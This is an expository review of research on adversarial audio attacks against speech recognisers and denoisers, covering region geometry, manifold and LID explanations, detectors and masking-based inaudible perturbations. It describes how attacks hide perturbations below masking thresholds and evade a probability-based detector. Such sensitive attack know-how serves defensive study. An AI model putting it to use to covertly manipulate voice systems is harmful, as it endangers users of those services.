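A search for the smallest perturbation stops at the edge of a region, so its results will be fragile whatever the region's shape. When Carlini and Wagner allowed a perturbation about 10 dB stronger, the model still transcribed the target sentence after random noise at −30 dB was added. Judging by their average figures, the noise had about a third of the perturbation's peak amplitude. The region around the stronger example must therefore extend some way in most random directions, so it isn't a thin sliver.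 But the test doesn't show that the region is broad either. If it were a ball with a radius a third of the distance from the original recording to its centre, two perpendicular directions from the recording could not both reach it.

Carlini and Wagner also found evidence against a simple link between the number of frames and the difficulty of an attack. Longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence, even though more outputs had to be correct. They explain that a longer recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that already resemble the target.

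### Recordings that produce no text

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PhantomSound*, mixed recordings of the words "stop" and "backward" and submitted the result to Google's speech service, which returned no text. Google's image service, by contrast, labelled a mixed picture of a cat and a dog as 89% cat. Guo and colleagues conclude that the boundaries of speech recognisers are "non-contiguous", with each command surrounded by audio that the service rejects. An attacker who sees only transcripts then cannot tell how to change the audio to bring it closer to a target command.

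A single mixture is weak evidence, and the blank result may come from a rule that the service applies to uncertain transcripts. In the tests, Google's service was the most likely to reject unclear audio, while Amazon's always returned text. But a commercial rule does not explain everything, because searches that started from random noise also got stuck on empty transcripts on two versions of DeepSpeech.

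An empty transcript has its own region of input space, with its own boundaries, like any other transcript. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes an added sound that makes Whisper models return an empty transcript. Liao and colleagues measured a word error rate of 99.52% for this attack on Whisper's small model, close to the 100% that deleting every word would produce. Regions that give empty transcripts can separate one chosen sentence from another, which supports the view that the inputs causing targeted errors occupy narrow regions. If any error counts, however, these empty-transcript regions add adversarial directions.

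*PhantomSound* also describes an attack that gets around the blank regions by adding fragments of speech 50 to 300 milliseconds long and keeping those that bring the transcript closer to the target. In one example, "stop" became "stopwhat", then "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". The attack reached its target in 68% of cases. Intermediate transcripts can connect two commands even where mixing them directly produces no transcript.

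### Success on commercial services

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) state the narrow view most directly in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, where they call the boundaries of speech recognisers "irregular and unstable". They compared the phonemes in original and adversarial recordings and found that some were harder to shift to the target than others, in patterns that varied between models. Because recognisers often decode phonemes in groups of three, one unchanged phoneme can prevent the recogniser from outputting the target word even if the neighbouring phonemes have changed. Guo, Sun and colleagues drew a wavy boundary to illustrate the idea but did not measure one.

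In another experiment, which gave erratic results, they computed 20 adversarial examples for the command "turn off the light", adding random noise to the audio at each step of the search. Every ten steps they submitted the current version to three commercial services and counted an example as successful if the service returned the command.

| Maximum noise, in 16-bit units | Baidu | iFlytek | Alibaba |
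|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4,000 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 8,000 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 12,500 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 17,500 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 20,000 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 25,000 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The success rates are imprecise because each noise level had only 20 attempts. A result of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 10 successes to none on Baidu's service. If both noise levels were equally effective and the attempts were independent, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand experiments.

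The way Guo, Sun and colleagues produced the examples probably explains this result better than an irregular boundary does. For instance, their search may have worked badly at a noise level of 12,500. Success rose and fell at nearly the same noise levels on all three services, and it would be a strange coincidence if three separate models had irregular boundaries that all defeated the attack at 12,500. The researchers themselves suggest that noise disrupts the context that links neighbouring sounds.

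At 20,000, the noise completely covered the original sound, so the 12 successes on Baidu's service at that level are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Each success or failure shows only whether a particular altered recording produced the command on that service. It does not measure how far away the boundary is or how much it bends.

### Why a curved region can still be broad

Supporters of the first view can accept that speech boundaries are strongly curved. Close to a recording, a perturbation r changes the loss by approximately

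g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient and the matrix H describes the curvature. Suppose that the loss must rise by 1 to cause an error, the gradient has length 1, and the permitted perturbation has length 2. Without curvature, a step perpendicular to the gradient has no effect. If the curvature along that step is 0.5, the same step raises the loss by ½ × 0.5 × 2², or exactly 1, and causes an error. Curvature of the opposite sign would remove directions, so a finding that the loss is curved does not by itself say whether the region is narrow.

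In image classifiers, strong curvature is associated with greater vulnerability. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples makes the loss much less curved (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018). Networks they trained directly to reduce curvature became about as robust as those trained on adversarial examples. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the local geometry of image networks as "approximately smooth", despite high curvature in certain adversarial directions. It infers this from the success of attacks that follow the gradient, since a very irregular surface would trap them.

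The same inference applies to speech, where repeated steps succeed even though a single step fails. When Han and colleagues let their attack change every audio sample, it produced the chosen sentence for at least 96% of recordings on five of their six models, and for 87% on Whisper. On one of the newer models, SpeechBrain's Transducer, the average SNR was 52.6 dB, so the speech had more than 400 times the amplitude of the perturbation. These searches took hundreds or thousands of steps, so their paths could have bent considerably, and they did not measure the width of the regions they reached.

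Researchers could distinguish between the two views by counting perpendicular directions in a current recogniser such as Whisper and measuring the distance to the boundary along each. If the narrow view is right, the distance for a chosen sentence should rise steeply after the first few directions, and most mixtures of those directions should produce some other transcript. Under the broad view, the distance should rise gradually, as Paiton and colleagues found for photographs, and most mixtures should still produce the sentence. Researchers would need separate counts for chosen sentences, empty transcripts and errors of any kind, because the narrow view could be right about chosen sentences and wrong about errors in general. Olivier and Raj needed 25 minutes for a targeted search on Whisper's medium-sized model. At that rate, finding fifty directions for one recording and one sentence would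 take about 21 hours.

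## The view that misleading inputs lie outside natural speech

According to the third view, misleading inputs lie among the unnatural sounds right beside natural recordings in the input space. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, and choosing each one at random would produce hiss. Speech varies in far fewer ways because it comes from a few body parts, such as the lips, tongue and vocal cords, that move slowly compared with 16,000 samples a second. Training therefore fixes a recogniser's transcripts for natural recordings but puts few limits on its transcripts for the unnatural sounds nearby. This view concerns where misleading inputs lie, not how wide their regions are, so it could be true alongside either of the other two.

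### More dimensions than speech uses

Researchers who take the third view picture natural data as a surface, called a manifold, within the input space, much like a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room. The manifold has more dimensions than the paper but far fewer than the input space. A surface's codimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the number of dimensions of the surface, so the paper's codimension is 1. If natural speech could vary in 1,000 independent ways (a figure chosen only for illustration), its codimension in the running example would be 79,000.

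Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a key reason why adversarial examples are so common. To resist every perturbation of length ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the surface. This surrounding zone, or tube, has as many dimensions as the input space. Suppose that training makes the classifier correct within a distance ε of each of n training examples. If the surface has k dimensions and a k-dimensional volume V, the input space has d dimensions, and the surface doesn't bend too sharply, these balls fill at most this share of the tube:

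π^(k/2) × Γ(1 + (d − k)/2) / Γ(1 + d/2) × nε^k / V

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a two-dimensional surface, the formula simplifies to 2πnε²/(dV). If the surface is a square with sides of 20 units and ε = 1, a grid of 225 training points puts every point on the square within one unit of a training point. The balls then fill at most 29% of the tube in 12 dimensions, 3.5% in 102 dimensions and 0.004% in 80,000 dimensions.

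These percentages overstate the gap. In a high-dimensional space, almost all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball of radius 1 reaches that edge only directly above its centre. Balls of radius √2 would cover everything above the square. A low percentage means that training does not determine the labels in the gaps, but a network may still get them right.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a network on two such squares, one for each class, placed two units apart. They trained it on adversarial perturbations of length up to 1, starting from 450 training points. Shorter perturbations could still mislead it, and the length needed fell as they added dimensions. Using 6,498 training points made the network more robust, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no mistakes with the original 450. High codimension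 makes adversarial examples possible, but whether a classifier has any depends on how it labels points away from the data.

They also measured the direction of the perturbations, using one circle inside another as the two classes. If the third view is right, a misleading perturbation should point away from the circle, nearly perpendicular to it. Most did, but so do most random directions in a space with many dimensions. The right-hand column of the table follows from geometry alone.

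| Codimension of the circles | Computed perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At a codimension of 1 or 10, the attack's perturbations clearly tend to point away from the data. At 500, they are slightly less perpendicular to the data surface than random ones. The codimension of speech is probably in the tens of thousands, so almost any perturbation leads away from natural recordings, whether or not it misleads the model. Finding that an adversarial example lies off the surface is therefore weak evidence about why it misleads the model.

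An input can lie outside natural speech without misleading a recogniser. White noise moves a recording away from natural speech in every dimension, yet Whisper withstands far more of it than of a computed perturbation. Real recordings also contain some background noise, so training data extend slightly into the space around clean speech.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin suggest why a decision boundary would pass close to natural data without cutting through it. If all natural recordings were points on a horizontal line, with recordings of "yes" on the left and "no" on the right, a model could transcribe them correctly with any boundary that crosses the line between the two groups. If the boundary is vertical, a recording one unit from the crossing point is also one unit from the boundary.

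If we tilt the boundary around the crossing point by an angle θ, every recording on the line keeps its transcript, but its distance to the boundary shrinks to cos θ, which is only 0.16 units at 81°. The nearest misleading input is then almost directly above or below the recording, where there is no natural speech.

Real data have some thickness, so tilting the boundary changes a few labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for data that spread a thousand times less vertically than horizontally. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the label of only 0.2% of the data. This tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the data but would barely change the score on an ordinary accuracy test.

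A model can develop such a tilt by overfitting, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training examples. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages overfitting. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation reduced the tilt and weakened the adversarial examples.

Under the linear formula, tilting the boundary by 81° brings it 6.4 times closer and also multiplies the count of perpendicular directions by 6.4², or about 41. Broad regions of misleading inputs and a boundary tilted towards the data can therefore be two descriptions of the same thing. But the calculation assumes flat boundaries, and the loss that Carlini and Wagner measured around a recording was far from linear.

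### Measuring how many ways data vary nearby

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions data vary in around a given point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many evenly scattered points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. The exponent, 2 or 3, is the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply a general version of this idea to image classifiers. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r, then

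LID = the limit of r × F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero.

When F(r) grows in proportion to r^m, this gives m. In practice, researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹, with i running from 1 to k − 1.

When k is 4, the estimate is 1.3 if the three closest neighbours are at 25%, 50% and 75% of the distance to the fourth, and 7.9 if they are at 80%, 90% and 95%. A high value means a point has many neighbours at nearly the same distance and few that are much closer.

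Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID because a perturbation can change every pixel, pushing an image off its own surface to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces. They found a higher LID for all five attacks they tried on three image collections, and the difference was larger in the deeper layers of the networks.

### Noise and attacks in two speech models

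Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) applied this method to speech recognition in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They studied wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a similar model also trained to remove overlapping speech. Both models turn each short frame of sound into 768 numbers and revise them over 12 layers. For every layer, the researchers estimated the LID of each frame and averaged the results over 918 recordings of read English, each 5 to 10 seconds long.

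The researchers altered every recording in five ways: with white noise, the babble of many voices, a second speaker, and two untargeted attacks of 300 steps each. One attack maximised the CTC loss of the correct transcript. The other ignored the transcript and moved the last layer's activations as far as possible from their original values. The researchers tested SNRs from 0 to 40 dB. Both models started with a WER of 4%, and the table shows how many percentage points each alteration added.

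| SNR | Last-layer attack, WavLM | Last-layer attack, wav2vec 2.0 | CTC attack, WavLM | CTC attack, wav2vec 2.0 | Babble | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 94 | 96 | 84 | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 dB | 83 | 90 | 46 | 23 | 11 | 46 |
| 20 dB | 47 | 51 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 14 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 dB | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 dB, the last-layer attack added about 50 points, while babble of the same strength added one. At 40 dB, neither attack added more than four, though Olivier and Raj did far more damage to Whisper at that level. The last-layer attack caused more errors than the attack on the transcript itself, which is also strange and suggests that the CTC search was not finding the worst perturbations.

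The published figures for the two models are identical for babble, a second speaker and white noise, with all 15 results matching to two decimal places. The columns for babble and a second speaker therefore apply to both models. Two different recognisers would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

LID rose under every kind of disturbance at low SNRs, and the last-layer attack usually raised it most. At 20 dB, the increases were as follows.

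| Alteration at 20 dB | Rise in LID, WavLM | Rise in LID, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attack | 6.71 | 2.70 |
| CTC attack | 3.42 | 1.43 |
| Second speaker | 1.49 | 2.74 |
| Babble | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| White noise | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The WavLM column fits the third view well, but the wav2vec 2.0 column does not. In wav2vec 2.0, the CTC attack raised LID about as much as babble did, and a second speaker raised it slightly more than the last-layer attack did. The last-layer attack is also designed to change the model's activations, so it would be surprising if their geometry stayed the same.

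At 30 to 40 dB, ordinary noise left local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) close to its value for clean speech, while the attacks more often kept it high in the early layers. Ma and colleagues, who studied images, found the greatest difference in the deep layers. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues suggest that the later layers of speech models partly reduce the disturbance.

The figures are limited evidence about geometry because the calculation compares each attacked frame with other frames under the same attack, not with clean speech. A high LID therefore indicates that attacked frames scatter in more directions among themselves, but it doesn't measure their distance from natural recordings. LID also describes the model's hidden layers, so it cannot replace a count of adversarial directions around one recording in the input space. A perturbation could lie in a region with very few adversarial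 directions and still produce scattered frames.

The researchers also chose the number of neighbours, k, separately for each condition. They kept the values that gave nearly the largest rise in LID, then chose the one that was most stable across layers. This method favours large differences. For the last-layer attack on WavLM at 0 dB, it gave a rise of 16.0, compared with about 12.4 when k was fixed at 50 or 100. With a fixed k, the attacks still had the largest effect on both models.

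The white noise may have been quieter than its labeled SNR implies. The researchers generated it at a fixed strength and turned it down when it exceeded the limit, but never turned it up. For WavLM, it had the same effect at 0 dB as at 10 dB, as would be expected if the noise never reached either limit. Comparing the attacks with white noise at low SNRs is therefore unfair, and the comparisons with babble and a second speaker are more reliable.

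### Detectors as evidence about geometry

If misleading inputs lie apart from natural speech, a detector should be able to pick them out. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell attacked recordings from noisy ones using only each recording's 12 LID values. The probability that it scored a random attacked recording higher than a random noisy one was 1.00 at 0 dB and between 0.78 and 0.98 at 40 dB (guessing would give 0.5). When set to catch 95% of the attacked recordings at 40 dB, it also flagged between 11% and 69% of the noisy ones, depending on the model and the attack.

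Hardly any of the attacks at 40 dB misled the models, so the detector responds to the perturbation whether or not the transcript changes. The published success rates for wav2vec 2.0 also conflict with its error rates. At 20 dB, the CTC attack reportedly succeeded on 78% of recordings while adding 5 points to the average word error rate, and the last-layer attack reportedly succeeded on 2% while adding 51 points. The two columns look swapped. If the detection scores beside them are swapped as well, the lowest score belongs to an attack that barely affected the model.

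*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) examines the boundary more directly by mapping how DeepSpeech's loss and transcript change as a recording moves along the gradient and along one random direction perpendicular to it. Both stayed stable around ordinary recordings but changed sharply after a small step from a targeted adversarial example. The paper's detector, trained only on ordinary recordings, caught all the targeted examples but often missed untargeted ones.

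Carlini and Wagner had already found that the quietest targeted examples are fragile, but the maps also allow a comparison with everyday mistakes. Ordinary recordings that the recogniser got wrong looked like those it got right and did not overlap with the untargeted attacks. This suggests that errors caused by attacks arise in different surroundings from everyday ones. The researchers offer a simpler explanation: the everyday mistakes were milder, since an untargeted attack counted as successful only if it changed the transcript by more than 40%.

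They also accept that an attacker who knows how the maps work could search for a perturbation that still works after small steps in both directions. The area around such a recording might then look ordinary.

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023) ran this kind of test on another detector, which uses the probabilities that a recogniser assigns to possible letters or words at each time step. Adversarial recordings tend to spread the probability over more alternatives and make it change abruptly between steps. On the same scale as above, the detector averaged 0.99 at distinguishing adversarial recordings from clean speech and 0.97 at distinguishing them from noisy speech.

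The researchers then tested an attack that took the detector into account by penalising perturbations that produced unusual probabilities. On seven recognisers, at least 97% of the attempts still produced the target sentence, but they needed much more noise. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is averaged over short stretches of audio, fell from between 15 and 32 dB to between −12 and 4 dB. The drop was 14 to 33 dB, depending on the recogniser, which means the noise had roughly 5 to 43 times the amplitude.

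Adversarial examples with ordinary-looking probabilities therefore exist, but this search found them much further away. The result fits the third view if unusual probabilities are a sign of unnatural input. It would also make sense if the recogniser is uncertain near any decision boundary, because a search for the quietest perturbation ends close to one. A more inventive attacker might also be able to produce such examples with less noise.

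### Misleading recordings that sound natural

The strongest evidence against the third view comes from Liao and colleagues, who searched for misleading inputs among recordings that sound like real speech. They used the large WavLM model to extract a description of the sounds in each recording, then changed that description slightly. A vocoder, a network that turns such descriptions back into audio, then produced a new recording of the same person speaking the same sentence. They limited the change to 10% of the description's total size and penalised jerky or shrill sounds during the search.

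The rebuilt recordings raised the error rate of Whisper's small model from 4.75% to 75.43%. Rebuilding alone caused little of this increase, since the rate was 6.6% when the goal of causing errors was removed from the search.

Ten volunteers heard no difference between the original and the altered version in 86% of pairs. When they heard only altered recordings, they noticed no distortion in 92%. Their transcripts of the altered recordings had a word error rate of 5.47%, so they understood the sentences about as well as Whisper transcribes clean ones.

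Liao and colleagues also played the recordings to four versions of the model that had undergone adversarial training.

| Attack, computed on the original model | Original Whisper small | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) on the samples | 61.06% | 8.1–9.8% |
| Strongest other attack on the trained versions | 78.84% | 30.3–39.1% |
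| Altered features and vocoder | 75.43% | 67.2–71.3% |

A similar test in Mandarin gave character error rates of 65% to 67% on the trained versions. The attacks on samples might have done better if Liao and colleagues had computed them on the trained versions, but the vocoder attack wasn't computed on those versions either and remained almost as effective. Training had protected the model against added noise but left it vulnerable to changes in the speech itself.

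That result partly supports Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who predicted that training in small balls around the data would leave most of the space around the data unprotected. A rebuilt recording can differ from the original in thousands of audio samples and still sound the same, so it may lie well outside those balls. But on the third view, the remaining gaps should lie among unnatural sounds, and these recordings sound natural.

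In an early test, the attack also worked on audio played aloud in a room. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered sentences, spoken by three people, through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played in the same way. They tested only one indoor setting, at a fixed volume.

Defenders of the third view could reply that a recording can sound natural without lying on the surface of natural speech. People don't hear many small differences, and the search had plenty of freedom to create them. WavLM's large model uses 1,024 numbers to describe each fiftieth of a second, so its description of a five-second recording contains about 256,000 numbers, more than three times the number of samples in the recording. The vocoder learned from descriptions of real speech, and an altered description may not match any real utterance.

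Liao and colleagues' tests are inconclusive. They report that removing the penalties on unnatural sound made the speech worse and the attack weaker, which suggests that misleading inputs are easier to find close to natural speech. Yet reducing the weight of the same penalties made the attack slightly stronger. Applying Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' method to the rebuilt recordings, with clean speech as the neighbours, would show whether they lie among natural speech in a recogniser's internal representations.

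Even if they don't, the finding makes the third view a weaker explanation. If the surface of natural speech excludes recordings that people can't tell from speech, placing misleading inputs outside it doesn't distinguish them in a way that is useful to a listener or a designer.

### Accents as directions

Accent is one identifiable way in which natural speech varies. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) tested whether wav2vec 2.0 is especially vulnerable along the directions that encode it. Using 100 English recordings from Common Voice for each of seven accents, Parekh found eight directions in the model's third layer that identify the accent with 96.3% accuracy. An untargeted attack then tried to cause errors while moving the layer's values along these directions, and a control attack used eight random directions.

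| Condition | Average WER | Gap between the best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 32.7% | 21.3 points |
| Attack along random directions | 41.7% | 30.9 points |
| Attack along accent directions | 43.1% | 31.8 points |
| Attack with no preferred direction | 46.3% | 29.7 points |

The accent attack widened the gap by almost half, but random directions did nearly the same. Error rates were higher with the accent attack than with random directions for six of the seven accents, by 1.3 points on average. This advantage disappeared when Parekh shuffled the accent labels before looking for the directions, so it may reflect something real about accents, but it is a small effect from one model and one set of random directions. When Parekh ran the accent attack on each recording separately instead of in batches, the gap was 28.4 points instead of 31.8, a change more than three times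 as large as the difference between using accent and random directions.

The attack with no preferred direction caused the most errors. Recordings that moved further along the accent directions were also hardly more likely to gain errors (a correlation of about 0.07). Accent directions can contribute to misleading inputs, but they don't seem to account for most of the model's weakness.

The differences between accents give the third view more support. Developers trained this version of wav2vec 2.0 on English audiobooks, and the US recordings had the lowest error rate. The accent attack added 5 points to the WER for US speech and about 16 for Indian speech. A model may well be easier to mislead on recordings unlike its training data. However, Parekh did not control for recording quality, which may differ between the groups.

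Parekh's perturbations were about 60 dB quieter than the speech. In the running example, that is an average change of about one unit per sample on the 16-bit scale. The attack with no preferred direction still added 14 points to the WER. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues attacked the same version of wav2vec 2.0 through the same CTC loss, with perturbations ten times as large, but added only one point. Before any attack, the WER was 4% on their clean audiobook recordings and 33% on Parekh's recordings. Many of his recordings were probably already close to a decision boundary, so a tiny change was enough to add another mistake.

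## Whether limits on audibility remove the adversarial directions

A perturbation as faint as Parekh's may be too quiet to hear, but whether people notice a perturbation depends on the surrounding sound as well as on loudness. A loud vowel can hide a much stronger hiss than one that people would hear in a pause between words. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed must therefore stay within limits that change with the sound, and these rule out many directions that a limit on amplitude alone would allow. How much this matters depends on which parts of the sound a recogniser relies on.

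### How loud sounds hide quiet ones

In a silent room, each frequency has a level below which people can't hear a tone, called the threshold in quiet. A loud tone raises this threshold at nearby frequencies. The threshold can stay raised for a few hundred milliseconds after the tone ends, while hearing recovers, as Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dompteur*. A weaker effect occurs just before the tone starts. MP3 compression uses these effects, called masking, to decide which parts of a recording to discard.

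Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate the masking threshold from the frequencies present in each short window of sound. They treat the peaks in the spectrum as maskers. A masker with level p and position b raises the threshold at another position b′ to

T = p − 6.025 − 0.275b + s × (b′ − b).

Positions are measured in Bark, a scale that divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands. The slope s is 27 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency and −27 + 0.37 × max(p − 40, 0) above it, so a loud sound hides more above its own frequency than below it. Qin and colleagues convert the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, add them and convert the total back to decibels. The result is a permitted level, θ(k), for each frequency k in each window.

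For a single 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the formula gives roughly these limits:

| Frequency of the added sound | Highest level that the tone hides |
|---|---|
| 850 Hz (one Bark below the tone) | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 72 dB |
| 1,165 Hz (one Bark above the tone) | 59 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | −5 dB (the threshold in quiet) |

The permitted amplitude at 1,000 Hz is more than 6,000 times that at 3,000 Hz. Both amplitudes are estimates for an average listener and depend on playback volume. A recording does not specify that volume, so Qin and colleagues assume that the loudest component plays at 96 dB.

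### More energy in fewer directions

Suppose a sound consists of 100 cells, each covering one frequency band at one moment. A plain limit might allow a change of 1 unit in every cell, for a total energy of 100. A masking limit might allow 10 units in each of ten loud cells and 0.1 in each of the other 90, for a total energy of about 1,001. The masking limit allows about ten times the energy, but it permits a change of half a unit in only the ten loud cells, while the plain limit permits that change in all 100.

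If the recogniser's loss is linear and responds equally to every cell, an attacker can raise the loss by up to 100 under the plain limit and 109 under the masking limit. If the loss responds only to the 90 quiet cells, the attacker can raise it by up to 90 under the plain limit and 9 under the masking limit. So the masking limit protects a recogniser only to the extent that the recogniser is sensitive to quiet parts of the sound.

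Recognisers are often very sensitive to changes in quiet time-frequency cells, because their features are logarithms of energy. The same small change has a hundred times the effect on a cell with a hundredth of the amplitude. If only the size of the perturbation is limited, an attacker gains most by adding noise to quiet cells, and listeners would hear much of it. But a louder sound nearby can mask a quiet cell. The perturbation in that cell can then be stronger than the original sound and still be inaudible, so it can change the feature a great deal.

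### Building the threshold into the search

Qin and colleagues add a second term to the loss for the target sentence t:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + α × (average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)).

Here p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. With their windows of 2,048 samples, the average covers 1,025 frequencies. Noise 5 dB above the threshold at one of them adds 5/1,025 to the average, and noise 5 dB below the threshold adds nothing. The search can therefore put any amount of energy under the threshold without a penalty. (For numerical stability, the actual calculation uses power instead of decibels.)

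The search doesn't work well from scratch, so Qin and colleagues first spend 1,000 steps finding a perturbation with a small amplitude, as Carlini and Wagner did, then remove the amplitude limit and spend 4,000 steps pushing the noise below the threshold. They raise the penalty weight α by 20% if the model outputs the target sentence at a regular check, and lower it by 20% if the model doesn't at a less frequent check. Because the threshold is enforced by a penalty and not a strict limit, the final perturbation can still exceed it in places.

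*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) scales the gradient instead of using a penalty. At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient in every time-frequency cell by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the perturbation is below the hearing threshold. It stops adding noise to a cell once the noise there reaches the threshold plus an allowance λ.

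The method in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) includes the masking penalty from the first step and distinguishes tones from noise-like sounds, which mask more sound than tones do. Compared with a plain energy penalty, it reduced the noise and improved listeners' ratings, but the recogniser's output had more errors relative to the target sentence.

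### What listeners noticed

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible when they have shown only that it passes for ordinary background noise, or that listeners clearly hear it but can't make out the attacker's sentence. If a perturbation is inaudible, listeners can't tell the altered recording from the original, and only this result is evidence of adversarial directions below the masking threshold.

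Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, which combines a neural network with an older statistical method for finding the most likely words. They used one target sentence and 72 speech recordings, and ran the attack for 1,000 steps on each recording. The error rate in this table measures how much Kaldi's output differs from the target, so a low rate means the attack worked.

| Allowance above the threshold (λ) | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the threshold |
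|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 1.8% | 10.8 dB |
| 50 dB | 3.9% | 7.4 dB |
| 40 dB | 5.0% | 7.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 7.5% | 6.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 77.0% | 5.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 128.9% | 3.6 dB |

(The published formula for the last column has its sign reversed, but the figures make sense only as an excess.)

The masking limit clearly made the attack harder. In another experiment, Schönherr and colleagues chose recordings and targets at random and allowed up to 5,000 steps, and at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded even with an allowance of 0 dB. But that allowance did not keep the noise below the threshold, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies, so these results don't show how many adversarial directions are inaudible.

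The listening tests support the weakest of the three claims. In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and altered ones with 12.61%. Nobody understood the hidden sentence, even when the researchers played the perturbation alone. In a second test, 27 people rated altered versions of nine sounds against the originals. They preferred the versions made with masking to those made without it, but usually rated the originals higher still. Only one altered sound, a recording of birdsong, scored close to its original.

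Qin and colleagues made attacks that were closer to inaudible. They attacked Lingvo, which writes text piece by piece as Whisper does, using 1,000 recordings of English read aloud and 1,000 target sentences of similar length. Lingvo produced the exact target every time, although it had transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without mistakes. They then gave 77 people wearing headphones one of three tasks.

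| Question | Clean recording | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two versions sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are two recordings identical? (answered yes) | 85% for the same recording twice | 76% | 24% |

Someone who hears only the altered recording would probably not suspect anything, since the difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant. Listeners who heard both versions, however, picked out the clean one more often than chance, so the perturbations were not completely inaudible. When Qin and colleagues also required the perturbations to work in simulated rooms, listeners heard noise in 83% of altered recordings, compared with 6% of clean ones.

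Despite this caveat, 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts make it likely that almost every such recording has an adversarial example at or near the masking threshold, even when the attacker chooses the sentence to be transcribed. As with Carlini and Wagner's attack, these successes don't show how wide the adversarial region around each example is.

Liao and colleagues' attack on Whisper, which is newer than Kaldi and Lingvo, was also hard to hear. They altered the speech itself instead of hiding noise beneath it, and they did not try to make Whisper transcribe a chosen sentence.

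### Stricter thresholds in speech denoising

The strictest masking limits come from a different task, removing background noise from speech. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four recent denoising models. These models output sound instead of text, so the attack tried to make the output unintelligible rather than change a transcript.

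Because listeners had noticed earlier masked perturbations, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude, and by 16 dB for their listening test. They also accounted for masking up to 100 milliseconds after a loud sound and 20 milliseconds before it. After each step, they multiplied the amplitude of every cell that exceeded its threshold θ by 10^((θ − p)/20), where p is the perturbation's level in that cell, which makes the threshold a strict limit on the search instead of a penalty.

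Even so, three of the models turned intelligible speech into gibberish. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, held up better because its gradients became too large to compute reliably, so the search may simply have missed perturbations that would work. Tightening the limit reduced the damage mainly in recordings with little background noise or echo to mask a perturbation.

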